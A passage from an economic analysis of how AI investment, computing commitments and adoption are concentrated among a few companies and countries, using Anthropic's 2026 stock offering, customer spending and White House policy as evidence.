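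Money is also concentrated in a few companies. In November 2026, Anthropic and some of its shareholders sold $81 billion of stock in the largest public offering on record, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Rivals and suppliers are thus buying a share of Anthropic's future gains, as Christiano expected investors to do if they saw such gains coming. Their shares generally carry no votes, so the purchases spread Anthropic's profits much more widely than control of the company.

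Some of this money returns to the companies that invested it. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, which pays Google for cloud services. It is hard to tell how much of that business would exist without the investment, so the investment total is a poor measure of what customers outside the industry think AI is worth.

Anthropic's share price offers a rough check on the single-winner scenario. If the company had a 1% chance of one day owning half of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital, and shareholders could expect to collect, that chance alone would be worth $2 trillion before any discount for delay. The offering valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, most of which presumably reflects ordinary expected profits. Investors therefore seem to think such an outcome very unlikely, or doubt that they would be paid if it happened. Because a company that took over the world might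 not honour its shares, the price is weak evidence of how likely investors think the scenario is.

At least two developers can still afford to compete on this scale. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing through 2030. Anthropic's total runs to 2045, and it expects to spend only $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030, so OpenAI has promised to spend more over that period, although it now earns less. Such contracts could keep smaller developers out while leaving the largest ones in close competition, and they could bankrupt a company whose sales stopped growing.

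### Adoption by firms and countries

Spending varies widely among Anthropic's customers. About 250 organisations spent at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, and about 11,900 spent at least $100,000. The differences may partly reflect size, since a large bank buys more of almost everything than a small one. Whether they make growth uneven depends on what customers gain from AI. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no gains from it, so heavy spending isn't yet evidence that adopters are growing faster than other firms.

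Competition may be spreading the gains to smaller customers. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for the model it replaced, and Meta sells a simpler model for repetitive tasks at 10 cents per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that models read). Some businesses also use routing software that sends easy tasks to cheaper models. One would expect prices to fall when several suppliers have similar products. A developer far ahead of its competitors could charge more, or keep its model to itself and use it to enter its customers' businesses.

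Adoption abroad is harder to judge from one supplier's figures. More than half of the Fortune 500 were paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, compared with a little over 30% of the Global 2000, a worldwide list of large companies. This suggests an American lead, but Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, where many Global 2000 companies are based. In October 2025 Anthropic's second-largest market was India, a much poorer country than most of America's allies. As with earlier technologies, AI's early arrival in a country is weak evidence of how intensively people use it.

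The January 2026 White House paper on a second Great Divergence reports that some countries clearly lead in AI investment, performance and adoption, and that many measures of AI double every few months. It treats AI's future effect on growth as uncertain. Neither the paper nor the IMF's warning of a widening gap shows that AI has already caused output to diverge. A measure of AI can double every few months and still add very little to GDP, as Anthropic's revenue does.

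The White House also has a stake in the matter, since its paper presents American dominance in AI as a goal and technology exports as one way to achieve it. By Davidson's reasoning, selling AI widely may win America a large share of the industry's profits but make it harder for the country to outgrow its customers. America restricts chip sales to China, however, so its current policy spreads the technology to some countries while trying to keep it from the one most able to compete.
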